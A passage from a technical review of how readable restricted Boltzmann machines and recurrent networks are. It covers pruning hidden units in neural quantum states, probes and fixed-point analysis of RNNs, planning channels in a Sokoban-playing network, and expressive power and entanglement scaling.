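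Their larger study had a stricter standard. They trained 280 RBMs on rings of 8 to 20 spins, with two to five hidden units per spin and ten random starting points for each combination. All but one came within 0.1% of the exact energy. They classed a hidden unit as important if removing it changed either the energy or the correlations by more than 30%. Then they removed all the other units together and measured the energy again:

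| Spins in the ring | Energy error with only the important units |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 114% |

The figures for each ring size come from the number of hidden units per spin that gave the best recovery. The good result at 16 spins also required little pruning, since 40 of the 48 hidden units counted as important.

At 12 and 20 spins, keeping only the important units gave a less accurate energy than setting every weight and bias to zero would have. Mummaneni and Sajjan built the known signs of the coefficients into the problem, so the RBM had to supply only their sizes. An RBM with all weights and biases at zero would give every configuration a coefficient of the same size, and its energy error on these rings would be about 44%.

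You cannot detect this problem by removing hidden units one at a time. Removing one unit's factor from the wave function may change little if other units partly compensate, but removing many at once can greatly change the relative sizes of the coefficients. The units classified as important did preserve the alternating form of the correlations, so the classification captured something about the state, but not enough to reproduce its energy.

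The share of important units fell as the rings grew. Mummaneni and Sajjan cautiously suggest that larger RBMs contain more redundant units. The energy errors are evidence against this, because removing redundant units should cause little error. The share also depends on the threshold for counting a unit as important, and at 10% nearly every unit would qualify.

### Finding groups of qubits

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer and, like a spin, gives one of two results when measured. Qubits are entangled if their joint state cannot be described by giving each qubit its own state. *Neural quantum states for entanglement depth certification from randomized Pauli measurements* (Płodzień, 2026) examines whether the weights of a trained RBM reveal which qubits are entangled with each other.

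He used simulated measurements from states with known groups. One RBM modelled the sizes of the coefficients and another their phases, and together they reproduced the states almost perfectly. He then calculated couplings from the first RBM's weights with the small-weight formula, leaving out the hidden biases.

The method worked well for six qubits in three entangled pairs, where the couplings formed a separate block for each pair. It worked less well for ten qubits in three groups, where the couplings showed only one of the groups. That group had three qubits in a Dicke state, in which a fixed number of qubits are 1 and every arrangement of them is equally likely. The other two groups, of three and four qubits, were in GHZ states, in which all the qubits give the same result if each is measured along the right axis.

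The RBM had learned all three groups, so the failure was in interpreting its weights. The weights describe measurements along one standard set of axes. Płodzień had chosen different axes for the qubits in the GHZ groups, which made those groups look complicated when described along the standard axes. In a six-qubit GHZ state where every qubit used the standard axis, the couplings were fairly uniform, as expected when all the qubits belong to one group.

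A second measure recovered the groups of three, three and four. For each pair of qubits, Płodzień compared one qubit's weights to the hidden units with the other's and gave the pair a high score if they were similar. Like the couplings, these scores stay the same under any rotation of the hidden layer. But two qubits with weights near zero also score high, even if they are unrelated, so the scores are most useful for proposing groups. Płodzień tests these groups by training a second RBM with no connections between them and checking whether it fits the data equally well.

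RBMs trained on Dicke states, in which a fixed number of qubits are 1, can also have readable weights, but not always. Sotnikov, Iakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of global receptive fields capturing multipartite quantum correlations*, trained RBMs on measurements of 8, 16 and 20 qubits, using as many hidden units as qubits. When only one qubit was 1, the RBMs matched the true state with a score of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but their weights looked random. When more qubits were 1, the weights formed a clear pattern, with each hidden unit connected strongly to one qubit and weakly, and nearly equally, to all the others. However, the fit got worse, and the score fell to 0.605 for 20 qubits with ten of them 1.

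The easiest state to fit therefore had the least readable weights. This may be because many sets of weights represent that state well, so training need not produce a readable one.

The pattern was useful even though it came from poorly fitting networks. Sotnikov and colleagues turned it into an RBM with only two adjustable numbers. Each hidden unit has a positive weight P to its own qubit and a negative weight −Q to every other qubit, with all units taking the values 0 and 1. If K qubits are 1, the lowest energy comes from switching on the K matching hidden units, which gives

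E = −K P + K(K − 1) Q

The first term lowers the energy for every additional 1, and the second raises it for every additional pair of 1s. The energy is lowest at K = D when P/Q = 2D − 1, so a ratio of 19 selects configurations in which exactly ten qubits are 1. Sotnikov and colleagues found this short formula by examining weights that fitted badly. With it, the RBM represents the Dicke state exactly in the limit of very large weights.

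### Do a few low-order terms describe a quantum state?

All these readings involve looking for a simple pattern, such as a pair or a small group. Döschl and Bohrdt (2026), in *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States*, tested whether simple patterns are enough to represent a quantum state. They built a network whose output is a sum of products of spins, and they limited the order of each product, meaning the number of spins in it. A limit of two, for instance, allows single spins and pairs.

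Döschl and Bohrdt trained the network on a 4 × 4 Ising lattice in which neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. Its ground state involves only the two checkerboard arrangements. The energy error was about 10% with products of up to eight spins, about 1% with products of up to 11, and about 0.1% only with products of up to 16. Poor training doesn't explain these errors, because they also calculated the lowest possible energy for each limit on the number of spins in a product.

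The difficulty is that the coefficient must be zero for 65,534 of the 65,536 configurations, and a sum of products can cancel for that many configurations only if it includes a great many products. When the two checkerboards have equal coefficients, all 32,768 products with an even number of spins contribute equally, so the highest-order products matter as much as the lowest-order ones.

Telling phases apart is much easier. Products of one or two spins are enough to recognise this checkerboard order, and earlier studies of other systems distinguished phases with products of up to four spins. A person may therefore be able to identify the type of order from a few simple terms, even if those terms are not enough to reproduce the wave function.

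The high orders don't reflect physical complexity either. For the toric code, a model studied in quantum error correction, Döschl and Bohrdt restricted the network to configurations that satisfy a physical law. With this restriction, single spins and a constant gave an error of about 0.1%, and the results stopped improving after order six. The law makes the spins depend on one another, so a low-order product can carry the same information as a high-order one.

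This work doesn't directly refute the coupling formula, because Döschl and Bohrdt expanded the coefficient itself, whereas the couplings come from its logarithm. The two expansions can look completely different. A single pair coupling J in the logarithm becomes

exp(J v_1 v_2) = cosh J · (1 + v_1 v_2 tanh J)

Multiplying this by the same expression for spins 3 and 4 produces the term v_1 v_2 v_3 v_4 tanh² J, a product of four spins that did not appear in the logarithm. When every pair of neighbours on the lattice is coupled, the multiplication generates products of every even order. For strong couplings, tanh J is close to 1 or −1, and all these products have nearly the same size.

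Pair couplings alone can describe the checkerboard state very well. If the lattice wraps around at its edges, a coupling of −1 between neighbours in ln p(v) reduces the energy error to about 0.1%. An RBM can produce these couplings with 32 hidden units, one for each pair of neighbours, and weights of about 1.3 and −1.3. Döschl and Bohrdt acknowledge in an appendix that a few low orders in the logarithm can be enough if their terms are large. An exact zero would require infinitely strong couplings, as in the exact RBM for Dicke states.

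An RBM's readability depends strongly on which quantity we expand. The checkerboard state has thousands of terms in its wave function, but its couplings are 32 equal numbers.

### The Ising model as a rival in neuroscience

In quantum physics, the alternatives to an RBM are often deeper networks, which are harder to read. Neuroscientists also compare RBMs with the Ising model, whose parameters are the couplings between pairs of neurons. *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (Gardella, Marre and Mora, 2018) describes this model as the least structured distribution that reproduces how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together. Fitting it is a convex problem, so training has no separate local optima to get stuck in. Two laboratories with the same recordings should therefore obtain the same couplings, whereas two RBMs can fit the recordings equally well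 with different weights.

The Ising model has a coupling for every pair of neurons, so 160 neurons require 12,720 couplings, while an RBM with 20 hidden units would have 3,200 weights. Gardella and colleagues report that the Ising model is notoriously hard to fit to more than a few tens of neurons. They also note that setting its weak couplings to zero barely reduces its accuracy. As with the lattice proteins, a sparser and more readable model may lose little accuracy.

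More direct parameters aren't always more informative. In recordings from the salamander retina, total population activity explained about half of the pairwise correlations between neurons. An Ising model would have to represent this shared activity with thousands of small couplings. An RBM could represent it with one hidden unit connected to every neuron, which would be easier to recognise. The Ising model is more convenient for questions about a particular pair of neurons.

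Gardella and colleagues describe another alternative, the cascaded logistic model. Like an RNN, it is autoregressive, but it has no hidden state and each weight belongs to a specific pair of neurons. It is easier to fit than the Ising model, but its results depend on the order in which the researcher lists the neurons.

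## What can be read from the hidden states of a recurrent network?

Researchers can convert the weights of an RBM into couplings even when they can't tell what any single hidden unit represents. There is no comparable conversion for RNNs, so researchers usually study an RNN's hidden state to find out what it has learned, and what they need to look for differs from task to task.

### The three-spin chain in an RNN

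In the three-spin chain, spin 2 is coupled to spins 1 and 3, which are correlated only because each tends to match spin 2. An RNN that reads the spins in the order 1, 2, 3 can represent this distribution simply. Spin 1 is equally likely to be up or down, and each later spin matches the one before it with probability 0.79. A spin's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being up to its probability of being down. For spins 2 and 3, the log-odds are 1.33 times the value of the previous spin.

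One hidden unit is enough. It computes h = tanh(w x) from the last spin x, and the log-odds of the next spin are u h. Since x is always +1 or −1, any input weight w and output weight u will do if

u tanh(w) = 1.33

An input weight of 0.5 works with an output weight of 2.87, and an input weight of 2 works with an output weight of 1.37. None of these weights matches the coupling of 0.66.

In this network, the old hidden state has no influence on the new one. Spins 1 and 3 are still correlated, because the RNN uses spin 1 to draw spin 2 and then uses spin 2 to draw spin 3. Part of an RNN's memory can therefore lie in the spins it has already generated, and analyzing only the hidden state would miss it.

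The RNN has a harder job if it reads the same spins in the order 1, 3, 2:

| Reading order | Log-odds of the second spin read | Log-odds of the third spin read |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 v_1 | 1.33 v_2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.70 v_1 | 1.33 (v_1 + v_3) |

The factor of 0.70 reflects the correlation of 0.34 between spins 1 and 3, so the RNN has to learn a dependence that isn't a coupling. Before the last step, its hidden state also has to reflect both earlier spins instead of only the most recent one.

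A single hidden unit without biases can't reproduce the chain's log-odds. When spins 1 and 3 differ, spin 2 has even odds, so their effects on the unit must cancel. When they agree, the unit's input is therefore twice what it was after spin 1 alone. Doubling the input of a tanh unit at most doubles its output, which would raise the log-odds from 0.70 to no more than 1.40, but the chain requires 2.65. Two hidden units are enough, for example with input weights of 0.5 and 1 and output weights of about 10 and −5. A researcher who saw these weights would have no reason to suspect a chain with two equal couplings.

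The conversion works for an RBM because ln p(v) has a separate term for each hidden unit, and each term depends on one weighted sum of the spins. In an RNN, ln p(v) instead has a term for each spin. These terms all share the same weights, and each depends on the earlier spins through nested tanh functions.

Researchers could still calculate couplings from an RNN's output. To find J_13, they would fix spin 2 and compute the probabilities of the four settings of spins 1 and 3:

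J_13 = ¼ ln [ p(up, up) p(down, down) / ( p(up, down) p(down, up) ) ]

For the chain, the formula correctly gives zero in either reading order. If there are triple couplings, the result depends on the values of the fixed spins, so researchers would have to average over many settings. The formula works for any model that supplies ratios of probabilities, including an RBM, but it doesn't explain how the RNN computes those probabilities.

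Reading order matters more on a two-dimensional grid. McNaughton and Hibat-Allah (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Quantum States*, describe a zigzag path that runs along one row and back along the next. On a 6 × 6 grid, a spin and its neighbour in the next row can be 11 steps apart on this path. If only neighbours are coupled, the next spin can depend on up to six earlier spins that border the unread part of the grid, compared with one in a chain. Their two-dimensional RNN therefore passes each site the hidden states of two neighbours, one in the same row and one in the previous row. *Geometry-Induced Long-Range Correlations in Recurrent Neural Network Quantum States* instead stacks several recurrent layers, with longer connections in the higher layers, so that information about a distant spin can arrive in fewer steps. The contents of a hidden state therefore depend on the reading order and the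 design of the network, as well as on the physical system.

### Looking at single cells

The simplest way to study a hidden state is to watch one of its numbers while the network runs. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are gated RNNs that keep a separate list of numbers called memory cells. They trained the networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux operating system. Then they coloured each character of a text by the value of one cell at that point and looked for patterns.

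Several cells had obvious patterns. One started high at the beginning of each line and slowly declined until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code's indentation increased. A quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, even though training could not directly link characters more than 100 apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

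These matches are correlations, so they show that the cell contains the information, but not that the LSTM uses this cell to predict when a quotation closes. Karpathy and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a model limited to the last 20 characters. The LSTM did better on characters that depend on distant text, which suggests that it uses long-range memory, but the comparison doesn't identify the cells responsible.

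They also measured how often each gate was nearly open or nearly closed. Some cells almost never forgot their contents and could add up information over long stretches of text. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) calls such statistics "not easy to interpret", because they indicate how a cell behaves but not what it stores.

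Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* that most cells have no recognisable pattern. They also cite evidence that units with recognisable behaviour are no more important to a network's performance than other units. A researcher who studies only the recognisable cells may therefore misunderstand the network, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the whole hidden state.

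### Finding where the hidden state comes to rest

The hidden state of an RNN is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each update can move the point. If the input is constant, the state may settle at a fixed point, where further updates leave it unchanged. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed using fixed points to explain how a trained network works.

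One method looks for fixed points, which are hidden states that the network's update leaves unchanged, and for states that change very slowly. It starts from hidden states that the network visits during its task and uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust them to minimise half the squared speed at which the state moves. Near each point it finds, the method replaces the RNN's update with a linear approximation. The eigenvalues of this approximation show in which directions a small disturbance dies away and in which it grows.

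One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. The network had to store the sign of the last pulse from each input, so it needed eight memories, one for each combination of signs. Sussillo and Barak ran the optimisation from 600 starting states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles, which attract the state along every direction but one and repel it along that one. The remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

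The saddles appeared to lie on the boundaries between memories. To check this, Sussillo and Barak chose one transition and gradually increased the strength of the pulse that triggers it. Weak pulses moved the state towards a saddle, but it then returned to the old memory. Stronger pulses moved it closer, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The network responded as their explanation predicted, although they changed only the input and did not edit the hidden state directly.

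Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to a practical task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four types of RNN on three sets of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, in which they found about 500 approximate fixed points lying almost along a line. Positive words such as "amazing" moved the hidden state towards one end of the line, negative words moved it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. The network's final judgement depended on where the state ended up, so it was essentially keeping a running count of positive and negative words.

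The eigenvalues show how long the count lasts. A disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ with each word, so its time constant is |1/ln |λ|| words. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so about 84% of a word's effect along it would remain after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. In the next two directions, with time constants of about 100 words, about 17% would remain.

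Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the LSTM's update with the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The approximation predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10%, so the explanation describes single steps fairly well. But it can't replace the network, because the errors accumulated over a whole review and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. They didn't test whether the LSTM would fail if movement along the line were blocked, so the evidence that the LSTM uses the line is mostly correlational.

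The task may also have been unusually easy to explain. A simple classifier that ignores word order was correct on 93.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the best RNN. On IMDb film reviews, it beat all four RNNs. Counting words accounts for most of the RNNs' accuracy, but not for their advantage on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the gated RNNs also handled phrases such as "not bad".

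*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied such phrases in a simplified task where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained network again had a line of fixed points. Besides the slow direction that stored the count, its linear approximations had directions in which the effects of "not" and "extremely" faded over time.

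Researchers have extended the idea to more than two categories. With N categories, the stable states form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a line for two or a triangle for three. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) credits this result to earlier work and applies the same kind of analysis to intent detection, the task of identifying what a user wants from a request. The method works best when the network sorts its inputs into a few categories, because the researcher then knows in advance roughly what the hidden state must store.

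### Turning an RNN into a finite automaton

Some tasks require an RNN to distinguish only a limited number of situations. A finite automaton can represent these situations as states, with a rule for moving between them when a new symbol arrives. If researchers find a small automaton that behaves like the RNN, they can follow it by hand, which meets Lipton's strictest standard of readability.

The three-spin chain has a simple automaton. In the order 1, 2, 3, the network needs three states before it draws a spin: no spin read yet, last spin up and last spin down. In the order 1, 3, 2, it needs three more, six in total, because after reading spins 1 and 3 it must distinguish whether both are up, both are down or they differ. The distribution is the same in both orders, so the size of the automaton also depends on the reading order.

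To describe a trained RNN as an automaton, researchers have to discover the automaton's states. They can divide the RNN's hidden states into groups and record how each input symbol moves the network from one group to another. If two hidden states in the same group lead to different answers after the same further input, the group is too broad and must be split. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav combined such a grouping with an algorithm that builds an automaton from the RNN's classifications of chosen strings. When the automaton and the grouping disagree about a string, the method checks the RNN's classification and corrects whichever is wrong.

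Comparing the automaton's behaviour directly with the RNN's gives stronger evidence than a visual pattern in one cell. This approach doesn't suit every task, because it may take a very large automaton to represent an RNN that keeps a finely graded count, as in the sentiment example.

### Reading plans in a game-playing RNN

The most detailed recent readings come from RNNs that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. Researchers wanted to know whether these networks plan ahead.

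These networks have three recurrent layers and update them three times before each move. Their hidden state is arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The networks use the same weights at every square. A channel is one of these 32 numbers across the whole board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues used linear probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). These are simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. They recorded the network's memory cells during 3,000 games and trained one probe to predict the direction in which the next box would leave each square. Another probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter each square. Both did much better than similar probes trained on the visible board. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes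 to targets.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the memory cells. Counting rotated and reflected copies, they built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to a target. The network normally took the short route. To redirect it, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the player take the long path in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the long path in 80.6%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. Editing the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding in 56.2% of attempts compared with 31.5% for untrained patterns.

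Because these levels were specially designed, the results don't show how well the method works in ordinary play. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested probes on difficult standard levels. They compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often editing the hidden state changed the network's behaviour as intended:

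| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, maximum 100) | Edits that had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing its pattern almost never changed the network's actions. If the researchers had measured only prediction, they could easily have concluded that the network relied on this information. Edits using the box-direction probe were much more successful. Some failed because the network avoided pushing a box into a position where it would get stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck.

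The box-direction plan also helped explain why the network sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move. The plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the network gains extra computing time by delaying. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained a network with a smaller penalty for standing still. It replaced some of the circling with standing still, but the total delay stayed the same.

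### Reading the weights of the same RNN

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read much of the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand and called 59 of them path channels, because these represent the future routes of the boxes and the player. In one channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. They could find no clear meaning for 21 other channels.

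They tested these labels by ablation, removing the information a channel had carried over from earlier steps while letting the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. Ablating all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Ablating a random selection of 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

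Editing the box channels also redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, about the same as the earlier probe's 82.5% given the margins of error. Editing the player channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Once the channels had clear meanings, the weights between them became readable too. Some weights start a route beside a box or target. Others extend it one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest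 route remains.

They tested parts of this explanation by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections between the channels for moving a box down and moving it right. Both routes then stayed active, as expected if those connections normally make the routes compete. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The network then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Similar channels and weights appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

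Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search, meaning that the network generates several plans and chooses the best. Bush and colleagues saw signs of a search from both ends of each route, but their evidence came from looking at how the decoded plans developed. The 2024 Sokoban study found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. The later work on path channels supports a form of search, because it shows how routes grow from both ends and compete. However, the values in these channels act only loosely as a score, and the network tends to select shorter routes mainly because they connect sooner.

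These results weaken the claim that an RNN's weights are unreadable because it uses them at every step. The Sokoban network reuses its weights at every step and every square, but each part of its hidden state belongs to a particular place on the board, so a weight can mean "continue this route one square to the right". RBM weights are readable for a similar reason, since each belongs to a particular variable. An ordinary RNN has no such link between its hidden state and the data unless training creates one. Researchers have built other recurrent networks to be readable, but nobody chose the Sokoban design for that purpose, and it was already among the best for the game.

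### Hidden states that represent quantum systems

Physicists often describe the hidden state of an RNN wave function as a memory. *From Tensor Network Quantum States to Tensorial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) calls it a summary of the earlier spins that compresses an exponential amount of information. Hibat-Allah and colleagues infer from the update equations that the hidden state encodes those spins. Both descriptions follow from the network's design and would apply to almost any working RNN wave function, so they don't identify which features of the spins a trained network keeps.

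A search found no studies that directly examine what can be read from a recurrent network's hidden states, though some may exist. The closest evidence is about how large the hidden state needs to be. For chains of up to 100 spins, McNaughton and Hibat-Allah obtained nearly the same energies with hidden states of 128 and 256 numbers. Half of the larger state may be unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't show what information the rest contains.

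Fixed-point analysis could be a natural next step, because an RNN wave function applies the same update at every site of a chain. Researchers would need to adapt the method, which usually holds the input constant, because the network receives a new spin at every step and can carry part of its memory in those spins.

*Emergent Quantum Mechanics in an Introspective Machine Learning Architecture* (2019) examined the hidden states of an RNN in a related problem. The network received the potential acting on a quantum particle at successive points and had to predict the particle's density, which is how likely it is to be found at each point. The wave function would have been the most compact thing to store, since its real and imaginary parts are only two numbers. But the prediction error fell sharply only when the hidden state had at least three numbers. With three, the hidden states corresponded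 to the density and two related quantities, so the RNN had learned a rule for the density itself instead of discovering the wave function. The hidden state was readable, but a physicist looking only for the wave function would have missed this.

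## Does a recurrent network have more expressive power than an RBM?

An RNN can represent some distributions with a few numbers where an RBM would need an enormous number of hidden units, but the reverse is probably true of other distributions. So the usual claim that an RNN gives up readable weights in exchange for power is only partly true if power means expressive power.

### With no limit on size

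With enough hidden units, an RBM can approximate any distribution over binary strings as closely as desired. Le Roux and Bengio (2008) prove this in *Representational Power of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks* by constructing the network. If k strings have nonzero probability, k + 1 hidden units are enough. The construction assigns each of these strings a hidden unit that can switch on only for that string, and the unit's parameters set the string's probability.

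Le Roux and Bengio call the construction impractical because it could require as many hidden units as training examples. If every string of 30 binary variables were possible, it would need more than a billion hidden units. They also prove that adding a suitable hidden unit always improves an RBM's fit to its data unless the fit is already perfect.

A large enough RNN can also represent any distribution over strings of a fixed length. Its hidden state could store everything it has read so far, with a separate prediction for every possible beginning of a string, but this is just as wasteful. A distribution over N binary variables has 2^N − 1 free parameters, so a network with far fewer can represent only a small share of these distributions. Universal approximation is therefore no reason to prefer either network.

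Researchers often make a stronger claim for RNNs. *Geometry-Induced Long-Range Correlations in Recurrent Neural Network Quantum States*, for example, describes them as universal approximators of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. In the classic proof, by Siegelmann and Sontag in the 1990s, the network stores that memory in the digits of its hidden state's numbers. The proof requires unlimited precision and a network that can keep updating after it has read its input.

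Real RNNs have limited precision, and an RNN wave function normally makes a fixed number of updates per spin. A hidden state of 50 numbers with 32 bits each can take at most 2^1600 values, so the network is a finite automaton, though with far too many states to write down.

Within this limit, the type of update still matters. The memory cell of an LSTM can add 1 at every step, so it can count to large numbers. The hidden state of a simple RNN with tanh units stays between −1 and 1, so it can count only by packing the values that represent successive counts closer and closer together.

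An RNN's more practical advantage is that it can read strings of any length. An RBM has a fixed number of visible units, and each new variable needs its own weights. An RBM can partly get around this limit if the system looks the same everywhere. Pan and Clark (2023), in *Efficiency of neural-network state representations of one-dimensional quantum spin systems*, describe an exact RBM for the cluster state, a highly entangled state used in quantum computing. It has one hidden unit per spin, each connected to three neighbouring spins with the same pattern of weights, and this pattern can repeat around a ring of any length.

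### Parity and related functions

The differences are clearer when we consider network size. The parity of a string is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. For spins of ±1, parity is the product of all the spins, so it is an interaction of the highest possible order.

Suppose every string with an even number of 1s is equally likely and all others are impossible. With 30 variables, Le Roux and Bengio's construction needs about 537 million hidden units. In *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that, for N variables, N² + 1 hidden units are enough for any distribution in which a string's probability depends only on how many 1s it contains. That is 901 hidden units for 30 variables.

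An RNN can track the parity of a string of any length with two hidden units, because it only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even. To generate only strings with even parity, it also needs a way to recognise the last position, where it must output the value that makes the total even.

Martens and colleagues also describe a distribution that is only one operation more complicated than parity but requires an RBM whose number of hidden units grows exponentially with N, as long as the weights don't exceed an exponentially large bound. The inner product modulo 2 is a function of this kind. It pairs the variables, counts the pairs in which both are 1, and takes the parity of that count. An RNN that reads the two members of each pair consecutively has to distinguish only six situations, whatever the length of the string. If it reads the first member of every pair before any of the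 second members, its hidden state has to store half the string.

The RBM has trouble with such functions partly because of how it combines its hidden units. When units take the values 0 and 1, each hidden unit adds ln(1 + exp θ_i) to ln p(v), where θ_i is the unit's total input. This quantity is always positive, so one hidden unit can make a single string more probable than all the others, but making a single string less probable than the others is much harder. Martens and colleagues know of a construction that does this with N hidden units. An ordinary network with one layer of threshold units needs only one hidden unit, because it can subtract a unit's output as well as add it.

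The couplings would still be readable without this limitation. If some hidden units counted negatively, ln p(v) would still be a sum of terms that each depend on one weighted sum of the spins, so researchers could calculate the couplings in the same way. They would lose only the ability to interpret hidden units as extra magnets.

Adding layers, however, makes a Boltzmann machine harder to interpret. A deep Boltzmann machine has a second layer of hidden units that connects only to the first. Martens and colleagues present their result as a rigorous argument for deeper models like this. Le Roux and Bengio make a similar argument from the theory of digital circuits, where computing the parity of N inputs takes exponentially many elements with two levels, whereas it takes only a number proportional to N if the depth can grow with log N. But the second layer makes the hidden units in the first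 depend on one another. They no longer contribute separate factors to p(v), so the simple conversion into couplings fails.

Extra layers don't guarantee a better model either. Le Roux and Bengio studied deep belief networks, which are stacks of RBMs trained one layer at a time. They found that even with the best second layer under the usual training criterion, the network only reproduces the distribution that comes from passing the data once up and down through the first RBM.

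### Entanglement across a cut

Physicists often compare networks by how much entanglement they can represent. If we cut a system into two parts, the entanglement entropy measures how strongly the parts are entangled. It is zero if each part has a state of its own. Two spins on opposite sides of the cut add one bit of entropy if they are in a superposition of both up and both down with equal coefficients. The maximum entropy, in bits, is the number of spins in the smaller part.

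Under an area law, the entropy grows with the size of the boundary between the parts. The boundary in a chain is a single link, so the entropy stays roughly constant as the chain gets longer. Under a volume law, the entropy grows with the number of spins in the smaller part.

An RBM can easily produce volume-law entanglement because a hidden unit can connect spins at any distance. In a chain of 20 spins, ten hidden units could link spin 1 to spin 11, spin 2 to spin 12 and so on. If the coefficients are the square roots of the RBM's probabilities, weights of 1 give each pair an entropy of 0.45 bits. Very large weights give almost one bit per pair, which brings the total close to the maximum of ten bits.

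In an RNN that reads the chain from left to right, everything about the first half that affects the second must pass through the hidden state, but the RNN can still represent a volume law. A simple RNN can represent the same ten pairs with ten hidden units. Each spin's value moves to the next hidden unit at each step, and ten steps later it determines the matching spin. The RNN has about 150 parameters and the RBM has 230, including biases.

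A fixed size limits the entropy in both networks. If an RNN's hidden state can take K values at the cut, the entropy is at most log₂ K bits. A hidden state of 40 numbers with 32 bits each allows at most 1,280 bits, far more than a chain of 256 spins could use. An RBM that gives coefficients directly, instead of their squares, has a limit of one bit per hidden unit, but physicists usually use more hidden units for larger systems.

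The non-linear function in the RNN's update makes a large difference. A matrix product state (MPS), a standard way to represent quantum chains, has two matrices for each spin, one for up and one for down. Multiplying the matrices that match a configuration's spins, in order along the chain, gives its coefficient. The size of the matrices, called the bond dimension χ, limits the entropy to log₂ χ bits, so Lange and colleagues describe these states as restricted to the area law.

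*From Tensor Network Quantum States to Tensorial Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that any MPS is exactly equivalent to an RNN with a linear update and a hidden state of χ complex numbers. Each step multiplies the hidden state by the matrix for the current spin, so the weights can differ from site to site. An MPS would need a bond dimension of 1,024 to represent the ten matched pairs, while the non-linear RNN needs ten numbers. This example shows why an RBM may correspond to an MPS with an exponentially large bond dimension.

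The linear RNN has further limits on a two-dimensional lattice. Under an area law, the entropy across the middle of an L × L lattice can grow in proportion to L. The same paper describes a two-dimensional RNN that adds contributions from the hidden states of two neighbours. For a fixed χ, its entropy can grow no faster than log L. If the update also multiplies the two hidden states, the network can reach the area law.

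These constructions use carefully chosen weights, whereas *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* describes networks with random weights. For 20 spins and a hidden state of around 50 numbers, the average entropy of a standard RNN peaked at about half the maximum. Increasing the hidden state to 200 numbers raised the peak only slightly. Earlier work found that random RBMs with about 0.3 to 1.2 hidden units per spin come close to the maximum for a wide range of weights.

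In longer chains, the RNNs had hidden states of 40 numbers. With linear updates, the entropy levelled off or grew slowly. With tanh updates, it grew much faster, and for some ranges of weights it grew almost in proportion to the length (a volume law) in chains of up to 256 spins. This growth could eventually stop. Data from chains of up to 32 spins would have suggested a volume law for all the weight ranges tested, including some for which growth clearly slowed in longer chains.

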